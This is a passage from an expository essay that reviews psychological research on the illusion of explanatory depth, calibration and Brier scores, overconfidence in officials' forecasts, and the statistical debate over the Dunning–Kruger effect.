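People with about half the information and a control group who knew both sides rated their information equally adequate. The estimated difference was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. The two groups also felt equally competent to decide, but the recommendations of those with half the information depended heavily on which article they had read. About 88% of those who had read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and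 23% of those who had read only the case against. Both one-sided groups expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them, although the control group was almost evenly split.

Those with half the arguments were also more confident than the control group (0.71 against 0.65). This was an exploratory finding, but another comparison supports it: when people went on to read the other half, their confidence fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.67. The one-sided readers were probably more confident because their arguments agreed with each other, while the control group had to weigh conflicting arguments. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having fewer arguments from the effect of having only one side's arguments. A group that read some arguments from each side would have helped to separate them.

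Gehlbach and colleagues wrongly expected people who read the other half to stick to their first recommendation so often that they would still differ from the control group. Most did stick to it, but about a third in each group switched, and overall the two groups recommended merging about as often as the control group (52% against 55%). This similarity is weak evidence by itself, because the two groups had started on opposite sides and their average was already close to 55%. The switching is more encouraging, though Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that people were easy to persuade because they had no prior opinion about an imaginary school. In a 1979 study of capital punishment, on which many people hold strong views, evidence on both sides did not bring people closer together.

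These findings all come from one hypothetical scenario, in which participants had nothing to lose by deciding badly. Gehlbach and colleagues found similar results in an earlier study, but it was also about merging schools. They acknowledge that participants could not have known they were missing a whole set of arguments, and reply that people in real life often don't know either. That is true, but it makes "illusion" a rather strong word, because someone who trusts a coherent article with no hint that it is one-sided has not made an obvious mistake.

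The adequacy scale also covered more than whether there was enough information. It included whether the information was relevant, important, believable and trustworthy, and four arguments can be all of those without being complete. When asked directly whether they still had questions about important details, people in every group placed themselves near the middle of the scale, so they had some known unknowns. But people given half the arguments did not feel that they had more questions than the other groups did. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest listing open questions before passing judgment, though they did not test whether this helps.

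### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overlook gaps in what they themselves understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they understand how things work in much more depth than they do, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024) describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
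2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding of the four again.

Across variations of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil ran twelve studies and found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One would expect this difference if people rarely test their explanations. Someone who tries to name the capital of Australia soon finds out whether a name comes to mind, but she can use a zipper every day without having to explain how the slider joins the teeth.

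Visible parts seem to make the illusion stronger. A person can work out some of a bicycle's mechanism by looking at it, and may mistake what she can see for what she already knows. Later researchers found the illusion in children, and in experts as well as novices. A smaller illusion also occurs when people explain mental disorders.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) offers a partly different explanation, that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works inside. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how it uses radio waves. If participants take the first rating question in that sense, part of the later drop in their ratings comes only from understanding the question better. Rozenblit and Keil tried to prevent this by teaching participants the scale first, but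 a few examples may not overcome a lifelong habit of reading the question this way.

The drop in ratings also doesn't show that a person has located a particular gap. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that explaining one phenomenon can expose the illusion of understanding an unrelated one. A person who struggles to explain a zipper may therefore lower her rating for earthquakes without finding any fault in her understanding of earthquakes. The lower rating is a useful general warning, but she would still have to try explaining earthquakes to learn what she is missing.

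### Borrowed explanations

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) argues that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, especially when a model predicts well. In the 1690s, for example, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable, but his explanation would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Because his answer was correct, it gave him no reason to look for a fault in his reasoning.

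Shiffrin and colleagues treat illusions of understanding as inevitable, because the world is so complex that every explanation leaves something out. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, objects that an incomplete explanation is not an illusion. He would reserve the word for cases such as scientists ignoring contrary evidence or not realizing how limited their explanations are. This seems right. A physicist who leaves friction out of a calculation is under an illusion only if she has forgotten about it. If she left it out knowingly, she has at worst a known unknown.

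Another reply, *What Understanding Is For* (2026), by Motz, Magliano and colleagues, proposes asking whether understanding is adequate for its purpose instead of whether it is complete. This standard is sensible, since people don't need quantum theory to see through a window. But the difficulty remains, because people can also be wrong about whether they know enough, as the driver at the stop sign was when he honked.

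Search engines and AI may make such mistakes more common. Shiffrin and colleagues suggest that people feel they know something partly because they could easily look it up, and that this feeling will grow as answers become easier to get. They add that people may mistake a shallow explanation from a trusted source for a deep one. They are particularly worried about large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, because the models' explanations tend to increase users' trust, often regardless of whether the explanations are valid. The essay cites other research for these claims and does not measure the size of the effects.

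People can check their understanding with a simple version of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. Someone who has just read a chatbot's account of how vaccines work can close it and try to write out the steps from memory. If she gets stuck, she has found something she did not understand. But if the chatbot left out a step, she may write a fluent explanation that omits it too, and become more confident in the account.

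## Testing whether your confidence matches your accuracy

A person can explain something fluently and still be wrong about it. Claims with definite answers are easier to test. She can write down how sure she is of each one, look up the answers, and count how many were true at each level of confidence. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims she is 80% sure of will be true.

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review for a Pentagon research agency, describe the usual procedure:

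1. Write down many claims that you will be able to check, such as "Peru has more people than Chile" or "The parcel will arrive by Friday", with a credence for each.
2. Group claims with similar credences, for example all those between 60% and 69%.
3. Look up the answers and work out what share of each group was true.
4. Plot that share against the group's average credence.

The resulting line is a calibration curve. For a perfectly calibrated person, it is a straight diagonal. If it runs below the diagonal, fewer claims were true than the person expected, so they were overconfident. If it runs above, they were underconfident.

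Suppose she held ten claims at 90% and seven were true. That looks like overconfidence, but ten answers are too few to be sure. A perfectly calibrated person would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by bad luck. If she had held fifty claims at 90% and 35 were true, the evidence would be much stronger, since a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly less than once in 10,000 tests. Smaller errors take more answers to detect. With a hundred claims at 90%, a perfectly calibrated person will usually get between 84 and 96 right. Each confidence level needs its own set of claims, so a whole calibration curve takes several hundred.

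The claims also have to be reasonably independent. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, imagines an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Somebody will draw one coin and toss it ten times. It is right to have 60% confidence in heads for every toss, yet either all ten will land heads or none will. Similarly, ten predictions about a single election may all fail because of one mistake about turnout.

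### The Brier score

The Brier score sums up a person's accuracy in one number. It is the average squared difference between her credences and what happened, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0:

Brier score = average of (credence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. For the woman with ten claims at 90%, each of the seven true ones adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three false ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 2.5, which divided by ten claims gives a score of 0.25. If she had held all ten at 70%, she would have scored 0.21. If she had answered 50% every time, as if she had no idea, she would also have scored 0.25, so her overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what she knew about the subject.

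Lichtenstein and colleagues explain how the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the score into three parts. If c is the share of all claims that were true, then:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + calibration error − resolution

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's credence and the share of its claims that were true. Resolution measures how well a person separates claims that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely. For the woman's ten claims, c(1 − c) is 0.21 and the calibration error is 0.2², or 0.04. Her resolution is zero because she gave every claim the same credence.

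Suppose a friend of hers holds ten claims at 90%, of which nine are true, and ten at 50%, of which five are true. The friend is also right 70% of the time, but she scores 0.17 because she has some idea which of her claims to trust. Good calibration without resolution is not much use. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning, but this won't help people decide when to take an umbrella.

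### Score, rank and precision

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three meanings of "overconfidence". A student who thinks he got five questions right when he got three has overestimated his score. If he thinks he came top when half the class beat him, he has overestimated his rank. And if he gives ranges that he is 90% sure contain the true value, but only half of them do, he has overestimated the precision of his beliefs.

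Researchers had often treated the three as one trait. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, some easy and some very hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, the students estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Moore and Healy then compared how far ahead the students thought they were with how far ahead they really were.

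| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Error in own score | Error in lead over the other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than other people. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others.

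Moore and Healy explain this by the students having less information about other people's scores than about their own. Suppose a student expects to get about 5 out of 10, but the quiz is hard and her impression afterwards is that she got 1. She knows this impression may be wrong, so she estimates her score at somewhere between 1 and 5, perhaps 1.8. She knows even less about how other people did, so her estimate for them stays closer to what she expected before the quiz, perhaps 3. If everyone got 1, she has overestimated her own score by 0.8 and wrongly concluded that she is 1.2 points behind. After an easy quiz, both estimates are too low because they are drawn down towards 5, and her estimate for other people is the lower of the two.

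Part of the effect on hard quizzes is unavoidable, because someone who scored 0.71 has little room to underestimate her score. But the theory also explains findings that otherwise look contradictory. Smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, yet believe they are less at risk than other smokers. Beginners think they drive worse than average, while experienced drivers think they drive better. The theory also matters for the debate about why low scorers rank themselves so highly.

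Moore and Healy admit that their theory explains little about precision. The students in their study were too sure of their estimates on easy, medium and hard quizzes alike. Ranges that should have contained the score about 90% of the time did so only 73% of the time. The rate was lowest (55%) for ranges given before the quiz, when the students had the least information.

### Ranges that are too narrow

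Researchers usually measure precision by asking for a range. For example, a person might give a range that she is 98% sure contains the length of the Nile. If she is well calibrated, the correct answer will fall outside such ranges about 2% of the time.

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tried this with Harvard students in 1969, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Nearly all were at the business school, and they knew the basics of decision analysis. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the truth fell outside one group's 98% ranges 46% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa asked another group for ranges so wide that only one correct answer in 500 should have fallen outside, but 40% did. When they asked for the minimum and maximum possible values, 47% still fell outside.

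Alpert and Raiffa then gave some groups a detailed report on their results and urged them to widen their ranges. Misses fell from 39% to 23% in two groups and from 21% to 9% in another, but even 9% was more than four times what it should have been.

Most later studies in the review found miss rates between 20% and 50%. In a 1973 study, Brown gave people long runs of past figures, such as eight years of consumer prices, and asked them to forecast the next ones. The true figure fell outside their range 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would never have missed if they had used the lowest and highest past figures as their range. Hession and McCarthy asked students to check that their 50% ranges held half the probability. Most of those who changed a range after checking made it narrower, although their ranges were already too narrow.

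Weather forecasters did much better in some studies. In two experiments, they gave ranges they were 75% confident would contain the next day's high temperature. They missed 27% and 21% of the time, close to the ideal 25%. This may be because they had spent years making forecasts and finding out the next day whether they were right. But another group, forecasting up to five days ahead, was badly calibrated, so experience in a field doesn't guarantee good calibration.

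How a question is asked also affects how well confidence matches accuracy. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked some people for 98% ranges and others for the probability that a quantity exceeded each of several given values, such as whether Canada had more than 25 million people. The true value fell outside the first group's ranges 34% of the time, and outside the ranges implied by the second group's probabilities 5% of the time. The given values may have hinted at the answer, but they may also have made people consider numbers they would otherwise have ignored.

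People who know that ranges tend to be too narrow may already have widened theirs, so telling them to widen their ranges could lead them to overdo it. To avoid this, a 2025 post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, suggests writing down a reasonable range without worrying about probabilities, then multiplying its width by about 1.5. The factor comes from Alpert and Raiffa's finding that 50% ranges contained the truth only about a third of the time. On a bell curve, the middle half is about 1.5 times as wide as the middle third.

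The blogger tried the method on the quarterback Tom Brady's career passing yardage. His first range, 20,000 to 100,000 yards, already contained the answer of 89,214. One example can't show whether the method works, and the right factor will vary between people and subjects. People who have recorded their own past ranges can work out a factor from those records instead.

### How widespread overconfidence is

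*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports the largest recent test. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments. For example, they estimated the chance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

Claims that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and claims they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so most of them would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The claims they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have useful knowledge, but 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

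The officials were also too ready to believe whatever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Like the experiments of Idson and colleagues, this result counts against support theory's prediction that the two answers will add up to 100%.

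Some randomly chosen officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Friedman calls this a significant improvement, and it is for two minutes' reading, but they still scored worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

Friedman's results come from quick answers to a survey, and he accepts that they measure intuition rather than finished analysis. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts had made with more care, and found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman still advises officials to treat a 90% hunch as closer to 60%. This is reasonable for someone with no record of her own accuracy, but it would make a good weather forecaster's estimates much less accurate.

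Other recent studies also found little overconfidence. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people judged AI-made videos. On average, their estimates of the share they had judged correctly were less than one percentage point too low, and their certainty about individual videos was about one point higher than their accuracy. But individuals' errors varied widely, and large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

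Withall, Mensink and Rapp (2025), in *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text*, had people read about natural selection. Readers' confidence rose in line with what they had learned. Warning them that the subject was complex did not change their confidence. Taking a test beforehand and hearing how they had done improved their calibration, probably because the feedback was about their own knowledge, while the warning was general.

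Overconfidence can also stop people from discovering what they have missed. Chicago Booth Review's *Think You're an Expert?* (2026) describes research by Samuel Borislow and Daniel Bartels on products such as cars and wine. Among 390 people, how expert they felt was only moderately related to their quiz scores. In other studies, people who felt expert were less likely to take advice or look for more information before choosing. A car buyer who has never heard of a useful feature is unlikely to learn of it if she doesn't ask anyone.

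### Whether miscalibration is irrational

Suppose only 60% of the claims a person is 80% confident in are true. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky would say that something is wrong with the person's confidence levels, because they held that probability judgments should be calibrated. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that the questions may be at fault.

Lichtenstein and colleagues had noticed the difficulty themselves. Their example is the question of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Many people associate potatoes with Ireland, and although such associations are often a good guide, this one suggests the wrong answer. A test with many such questions will make sensible people look overconfident. Gigerenzer's solution is to draw questions at random from a familiar subject, and people do look less overconfident on those tests. Moore and Healy suggest this is partly because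 a random draw includes easy questions, on which people tend to underestimate themselves.

Dorst drew his questions at random. He recruited 200 Americans and showed each of them 20 random pairs from the 20 largest US cities, asking which city had more people and how confident they were. Their average confidence was 80%, but only 68% of their answers were right, so a random draw did not close the gap. He then separated the questions by how often people got them right:

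| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Easy (at least 75% correct) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Hard (under 75% correct) | 75.1% | 45.2% |

People were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect, and many see it as evidence that people irrationally fail to allow for difficulty.

Dorst argues that perfectly rational people would show the effect too. He imagines Bianca, who can tell from the markings on a coin exactly how likely it is to land heads. She states the right probability for each of many coins, whose chances of heads range from 50% to 100%, so she is perfectly calibrated over all the tosses. When few coins in a set land heads, it is sometimes because the coins had a lower chance of heads, which Bianca saw and allowed for, and sometimes because of bad luck, which she could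 not have foreseen. In Dorst's simulation, her average confidence was 72.7% for sets in which 60% of the coins landed heads, and 77% for sets in which 90% did.

Researchers who sort questions by how many people got them right make the same kind of selection. On Dorst's hard questions, people did worse than chance, so whatever they knew about those cities must have misled them. They could not have known beforehand which questions these were. Dorst concludes that researchers should compare people with a simulated rational person taking the same test, instead of expecting perfect calibration.

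Dorst made this comparison with his own data. People's calibration curves were flatter than Bianca's, so they were not perfectly rational if the model was right. Adding large random errors to her judgments gave a better fit, but this version hardly ever produced questions as hard as the real ones. In 8 million simulated tests, the share correct fell to 51.5% or lower only 183 times, while the real figure for the hard questions was 45.2%. A third version, in which a person's evidence could be misleading about a whole subject, fitted well, but he thought of applying it only after seeing the results, which he calls preliminary. His argument is a good reason not to infer irrationality from the hard–easy effect alone, but it is much weaker evidence that people are rational.

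He extends the argument to ranges. To be 90% sure that the Amazon is between 1,000 and 5,000 miles long, a person must typically be 95% sure that it is at least 1,000 miles and 95% sure that it is at most 5,000. On a hard test, perhaps only 75% of such claims are true. If the two claims were independent, both would be true only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the time, so a rational person's 90% ranges could miss 44% of the time. They could miss even more often, because the two claims can't both be false, which makes it rarer for both to be true.

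That may explain some of the narrow ranges, but probably not all. Moore and Healy's students gave ranges that were too narrow even on easy quizzes. The people in Brown's study could see the past figures and still chose ranges narrower than those figures suggested, so misleading evidence doesn't explain their choices well.

Whether her errors are rational matters less to someone looking for gaps in her own knowledge. Dorst mentions Georgie, whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook. Georgie may have reasoned perfectly well from it, but she has many false convictions, and a calibration test would reveal them. Dorst himself recommends using calibration scores to learn how wrong a person's past judgments were and how to improve.

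### Questions nobody asked

A calibration test measures confidence only on questions that somebody thought to ask. Suppose a man is trying to work out why he is so thirsty. He could rate his confidence in a hundred claims about the weather, salty food and his new pill, and be perfectly calibrated across them. But if none of the claims were about diabetes, his score would be the same whether or not he had it.

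Ranges for quantities such as cost are a partial exception, because a total includes the effects of things nobody thought of. If a builder gives a 90% range for the cost of each house and half the houses cost more than his upper limit, he has evidence that he is leaving something out, though he may also be misjudging the costs he did consider. One reader of the Columbia post used to estimate the parts of a project he could identify, then increase the total to allow for others. His projects almost always came in on or under budget, although he sometimes added more because he expected to be negotiated down. Such a record can help a builder set a budget without knowing what he has overlooked. But it won't lead him to check whether his insulation is a fire risk if he has never thought to ask.

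## Judging your own competence: the Dunning–Kruger debate

People also have to judge their overall skill at a task, for example when they decide whether they write well enough to edit a colleague's report. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who score lowest on a test overestimate themselves most. Other researchers have since found this Dunning–Kruger pattern in many tasks, but they disagree about its cause. Kruger and Dunning think it occurs because unskilled people cannot see their own mistakes. Critics reply that the pattern would appear even if everyone had the same insight into their own ability.

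Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, describe a dual burden. Someone who doesn't know English grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and fail to notice the errors, because writing and checking take the same knowledge. Their opening example is McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks in 1995 without a disguise because he thought lemon juice on his face made him invisible to cameras. They do not apply the account to every skill. A bad golfer, for example, can see where his ball lands, and few amateurs would expect to beat Tiger Woods.

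They tested Cornell undergraduates and asked them to guess their percentile, meaning the percentage of their fellow students they had beaten. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and Kruger and Dunning compared the ratings with those of professional comedians. The quarter of students who agreed least with the comedians were at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 58th. In the other three studies, students guessed the rank of both their general ability and their test score:

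| Test | Group | Actual percentile | Guess for ability | Guess for test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (45 students) | Bottom quarter | 12 | 68 | 62 |
| | Top quarter | 86 | 74 | 68 |
| Grammar (84 students) | Bottom quarter | 10 | 67 | 61 |
| | Top quarter | 89 | 72 | 70 |
| Card problems (140 students) | Bottom quarter | 13 | 55 | 53 |
| | Top quarter | 90 | 76 | 79 |

In the table, the bottom quarter always ranked themselves lower than the top quarter ranked themselves, which contradicts the popular version of the finding, that incompetent people think they are better than experts. The closest thing to an exception is students' estimates of how many of 20 logic questions they had answered correctly. The bottom quarter guessed 14.2 and the top quarter 14.0, which is practically a tie with only 11 students in one group and 13 in the other.

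### The training study

Kruger and Dunning's best evidence for the dual burden comes from the card problems. Each problem showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and gave a rule, such as that any card with a vowel on one face must have an odd number on the other. Students had to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. The answer here is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 7, although nothing on the back of the 7 could break it. On average, the 37 students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 of the ten problems but thought they had solved 5.5.

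Half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a booklet that taught them how to test such rules, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and estimated their score again. The bottom-quarter students who had read the booklet lowered their estimates from 5.3 problems to 1.0, and their guessed rank from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. Those who had not read it raised their estimates from 5.8 to 6.3. The trained students in this bottom quarter marked 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for the untrained students.

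So on this test, not knowing the method did prevent students from seeing their errors. But the booklet in effect gave them the answers, which let them mark their own tests. The card problems are also unusual, because a student who misunderstands them can apply the same wrong method every time and be wrongly confident about nearly every answer. A low scorer on a grammar test is more likely to get some questions right, get others wrong and have doubts about many. The training study does not show that the dual burden also explains the grammar student's overestimate.

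Kruger and Dunning also invited back the bottom and top quarters from the grammar test to mark five other students' papers. The low scorers' marks followed the true scores less closely (an average correlation of 0.37, against 0.66 for the high scorers). After seeing these papers, the low scorers did not lower their estimates of their own rank, but the high scorers raised theirs, apparently because they had assumed other people found the test as easy as they did.

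### How a shared guess produces the same pattern

Suppose that nobody has any idea how well they did, and that everyone guesses the 65th percentile.

| Group | Average actual percentile | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

This looks much like Kruger and Dunning's result. On their first logic test, the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by 50 points and the top quarter underestimated theirs by 18. But in the imaginary example, the groups don't differ in insight, because nobody has any.

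Kruger and Dunning note that the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's, and argue that a purely statistical effect would make them about equal. That holds if guesses centre on the 50th percentile, but if they centre higher, the bottom quarter's errors will be larger. For example, if people have a faint idea of how they did, the bottom quarter might guess the 60th percentile and the top quarter the 75th. Their actual averages are the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles, so their errors would be +47.5 and −12.5, a ratio of almost four to one.

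People's guesses of their own percentile often centre above 50, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) cites a survey in which 94% of college professors thought they performed above average. In another survey it cites, 42% of engineers placed their work in the top 5% among their peers, so at least 37% of the engineers must have been wrong.

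On difficult tasks the effect can reverse, as it did on Moore and Healy's hard quizzes, where students thought they had done worse than others. If everyone guessed the 35th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by only 22.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 52.5, so the most skilled people would misjudge themselves most. The psychologist Katherine Burson and her colleagues proposed a similar explanation, now known as the noise-plus-bias account, in which people's guesses are only loosely related to how they did (noise) and cluster around a value that may be too high or too low (bias).

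Low scorers overestimated their marks as well as their ranks. On the grammar test, they thought they had answered an average of 12.9 questions out of 20 correctly, but the actual average was 9.2. Ranks do exaggerate the low scorers' error, and an article in Scientific American attributes the effect to this exaggeration, which it describes as gross.

### Regression to the mean

Luck can produce the pattern even among people who know their own ability perfectly. Suppose two students usually get 12 out of 20 on a type of multiple-choice test, and both know it. This time, one guesses unluckily and gets 9, while the other guesses luckily and gets 15. If both estimate 12, the first looks overconfident and the second too modest.

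When researchers sort people by test score, the bottom quarter includes many who were unlucky and the top quarter includes many who were lucky. On another test, their luck would probably be more ordinary, so both groups would score closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. Researchers can remove this effect by sorting people on one set of questions and measuring how far they misjudge their scores on another. The Dunning–Kruger pattern then becomes weaker but doesn't disappear. Any part of the pattern that comes from people guessing similar scores for themselves would remain, because it doesn't depend on luck.

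In 2002 the psychologists Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued that regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect could together explain the pattern. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) describe the replies in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. Kruger and Dunning reanalysed their original data and concluded that regression did not adequately explain them. Later, they and several colleagues ran studies in more realistic settings, corrected for measurement error, and still favoured the dual-burden explanation. Offering people incentives to be accurate did not improve their self-assessments, so laziness is probably not the explanation. These are good replies to the argument about regression, but correcting for regression does not remove the better-than-average effect, the optimism that people share when they guess how well they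 did.

The psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) looked for patterns that would not appear if everyone made the same guess about their score. If low scorers have less insight into how they did, their estimates should vary more than those of high scorers, and the line relating estimates to scores should curve, rising less steeply at the bottom. Magnus and Peresetsky report that Gignac and Zajenkowski found much less evidence for the effect with these methods than Kruger and Dunning had found with theirs.

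Magnus and Peresetsky attribute the Dunning–Kruger effect to the limits of the grading scale. A student who deserves 97 out of 100 can guess far too low but not far too high, and the reverse is true for a student who deserves 3. Halfway through a statistics exam, they asked 665 economics students in Moscow to predict their grades, with a bonus point for coming within three points. They then fitted a model in which each student's prediction is their true grade plus random error, with predictions kept between 0 and 100. The model reproduced the Dunning–Kruger pattern and, they report, fitted the data almost perfectly, so they call the effect a statistical artefact.

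The ends of the scale must have some influence, but this claim is too strong. To match the curve in their data closely, they had to set the random error at about 30 points, although the students' real errors had a standard deviation of only about 13. Even errors of 30 points would not explain Kruger and Dunning's figures. If people at the 12th percentile made unbiased guesses with errors that large, and every guess below 0 became 0, their average guess would be about 19, whereas Kruger and Dunning's low scorers guessed around 60.

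### Two stronger tests

Jansen and colleagues repeated the logic and grammar studies online with about 4,000 people each, and analysed data from 3,543 and 3,515 of them, respectively. These samples were large enough to examine each score separately instead of grouping people into quarters. Participants averaged 9.45 out of 20 on the logic test. Kruger and Dunning's bottom quarter had averaged 9.6 on nearly the same questions, so their "incompetent" students did about as well as the average adult in the online sample.

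Jansen and colleagues assume that a person starts with an expectation of how good she is and adjusts it according to how many answers she thinks she got right. Because her impressions are unreliable, she adjusts too little. This alone makes low scorers guess too high and high scorers too low, for the same reason that Moore and Healy's students misjudged their scores on hard and easy quizzes. If q is the chance that an answer is right, and ε the chance that she misjudges whether it is, then:

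chance that she thinks it is right = (1 − ε) × q + ε × (1 − q)

Suppose ε is 0.4. A person who gets 90% of her answers right will think 58% are right, and a person who gets 30% right will think 46% are. The 60-point gap between their scores shrinks to 12 points in their estimates.

The model fitted the data from both tests better when ε fell as scores rose, as the dual-burden account implies, than when ε was the same for everybody. In the best fit for the logic test, someone with no correct answers misjudges half of their answers, which is no better than chance, while someone with a perfect score misjudges 35%. The line relating estimates to scores was also curved, as Gignac and Zajenkowski had said it should be if low scorers had less insight.

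The statistical evidence for the second version is strong because the sample was so large, but the difference is small. Letting ε vary reduced the model's squared errors by only 1.0% on the grammar test and 1.6% on the logic test, and most of the pattern appears in the simpler version too. Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from each person's single estimate of their total score, without asking which answers they thought were right. They also used the same 20 questions to measure skill and error, so luck may have contributed.

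McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, avoided both problems with a much smaller sample of 151 students and graduates, most of them from the University of Edinburgh. Each puzzle showed a grid of shapes with one missing, and participants had 17 seconds to study it before choosing between two ways to fill the gap. They solved 48 puzzles that measured their skill and then 90 more, rating their confidence in each of the later answers from 1 to 4. At the end they estimated their score and rank. The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared again. Participants who did worse on the first set tended to overestimate their rank and score on the second set more, with correlations of −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score.

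McIntosh and colleagues used the confidence ratings to separate how much information people had from how well they used it. If two people identify faces, one from sharp photographs and the other from blurred ones, the person with the blurred photographs will make more mistakes and be worse at telling which of her answers are wrong. But she may be just as good at judging how much she can trust what she sees.

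In the study, d′ measures how well a person tells the right solution from the wrong one, and meta-d′ measures how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. The ratio meta-d′/d′ shows how efficiently she uses the information she has. Low scorers had a lower meta-d′, so they were worse at spotting their errors. But their ratio was no lower than anyone else's, which suggests they were worse at it because they had poorer information to judge from.

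Low scorers were also less confident than high scorers. Everyone gave similar confidence ratings to their wrong answers, but high scorers were much surer of their right ones. The weakest performers still rated their confidence at about 2.3 on average, although they did little better than chance. McIntosh and colleagues consider this appropriate, because the best performers gave similar ratings when they were wrong. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the scale ran from "very uncertain" to "very certain" without percentages. We therefore can't tell whether 2.3 was too high, as we could have with a scale from 50% to 100%.

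McIntosh and colleagues estimated how much of the link between low skill and overestimation came from performance and how much from the confidence measures. For rank, the link was −0.54, with performance contributing −0.69 and the confidence measures +0.15. The confidence measures therefore slightly weakened the pattern instead of causing it. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that their results refute the dual-burden account.

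This claim is a little too strong. The error in an estimate is the estimate minus the performance, so performance was bound to matter a great deal. People with low scores also tended to be bad at spotting errors, which makes the two influences hard to separate in a sample of 151. For estimates of score, the original analysis was inconclusive, and the clearer result came only after the researchers removed some measures, though they had planned this in advance.

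The direction of the errors is a better argument for noise-plus-bias. Participants guessed their scores too low on average (62 against an actual 77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect), and high scorers underestimated themselves by more than low scorers overestimated themselves. Noise-plus-bias predicts this reversal, which the dual-burden account gives no reason to expect.

| | Jansen and colleagues | McIntosh and colleagues |
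|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 3,515 and 3,543 | 151 |
| What people judged | Total score | Each answer, then score and rank |
| Separate questions to measure skill | No | Yes |
| Low scorers worse at telling right answers from wrong | Yes, inferred from total scores | Yes, measured directly |
| Main cause of overestimation | Prior expectations, plus low scorers' weaker sense of which answers are right | Differences in performance, with vague guesses |

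The two studies agree that low scorers are worse at telling which of their answers are right. This is hardly surprising, since someone who guesses on five-option questions will be right about a fifth of the time without knowing when. The studies disagree about whether this weakness explains much of low scorers' overestimate of their performance, or whether a vague, optimistic guess about their score would have produced it anyway.

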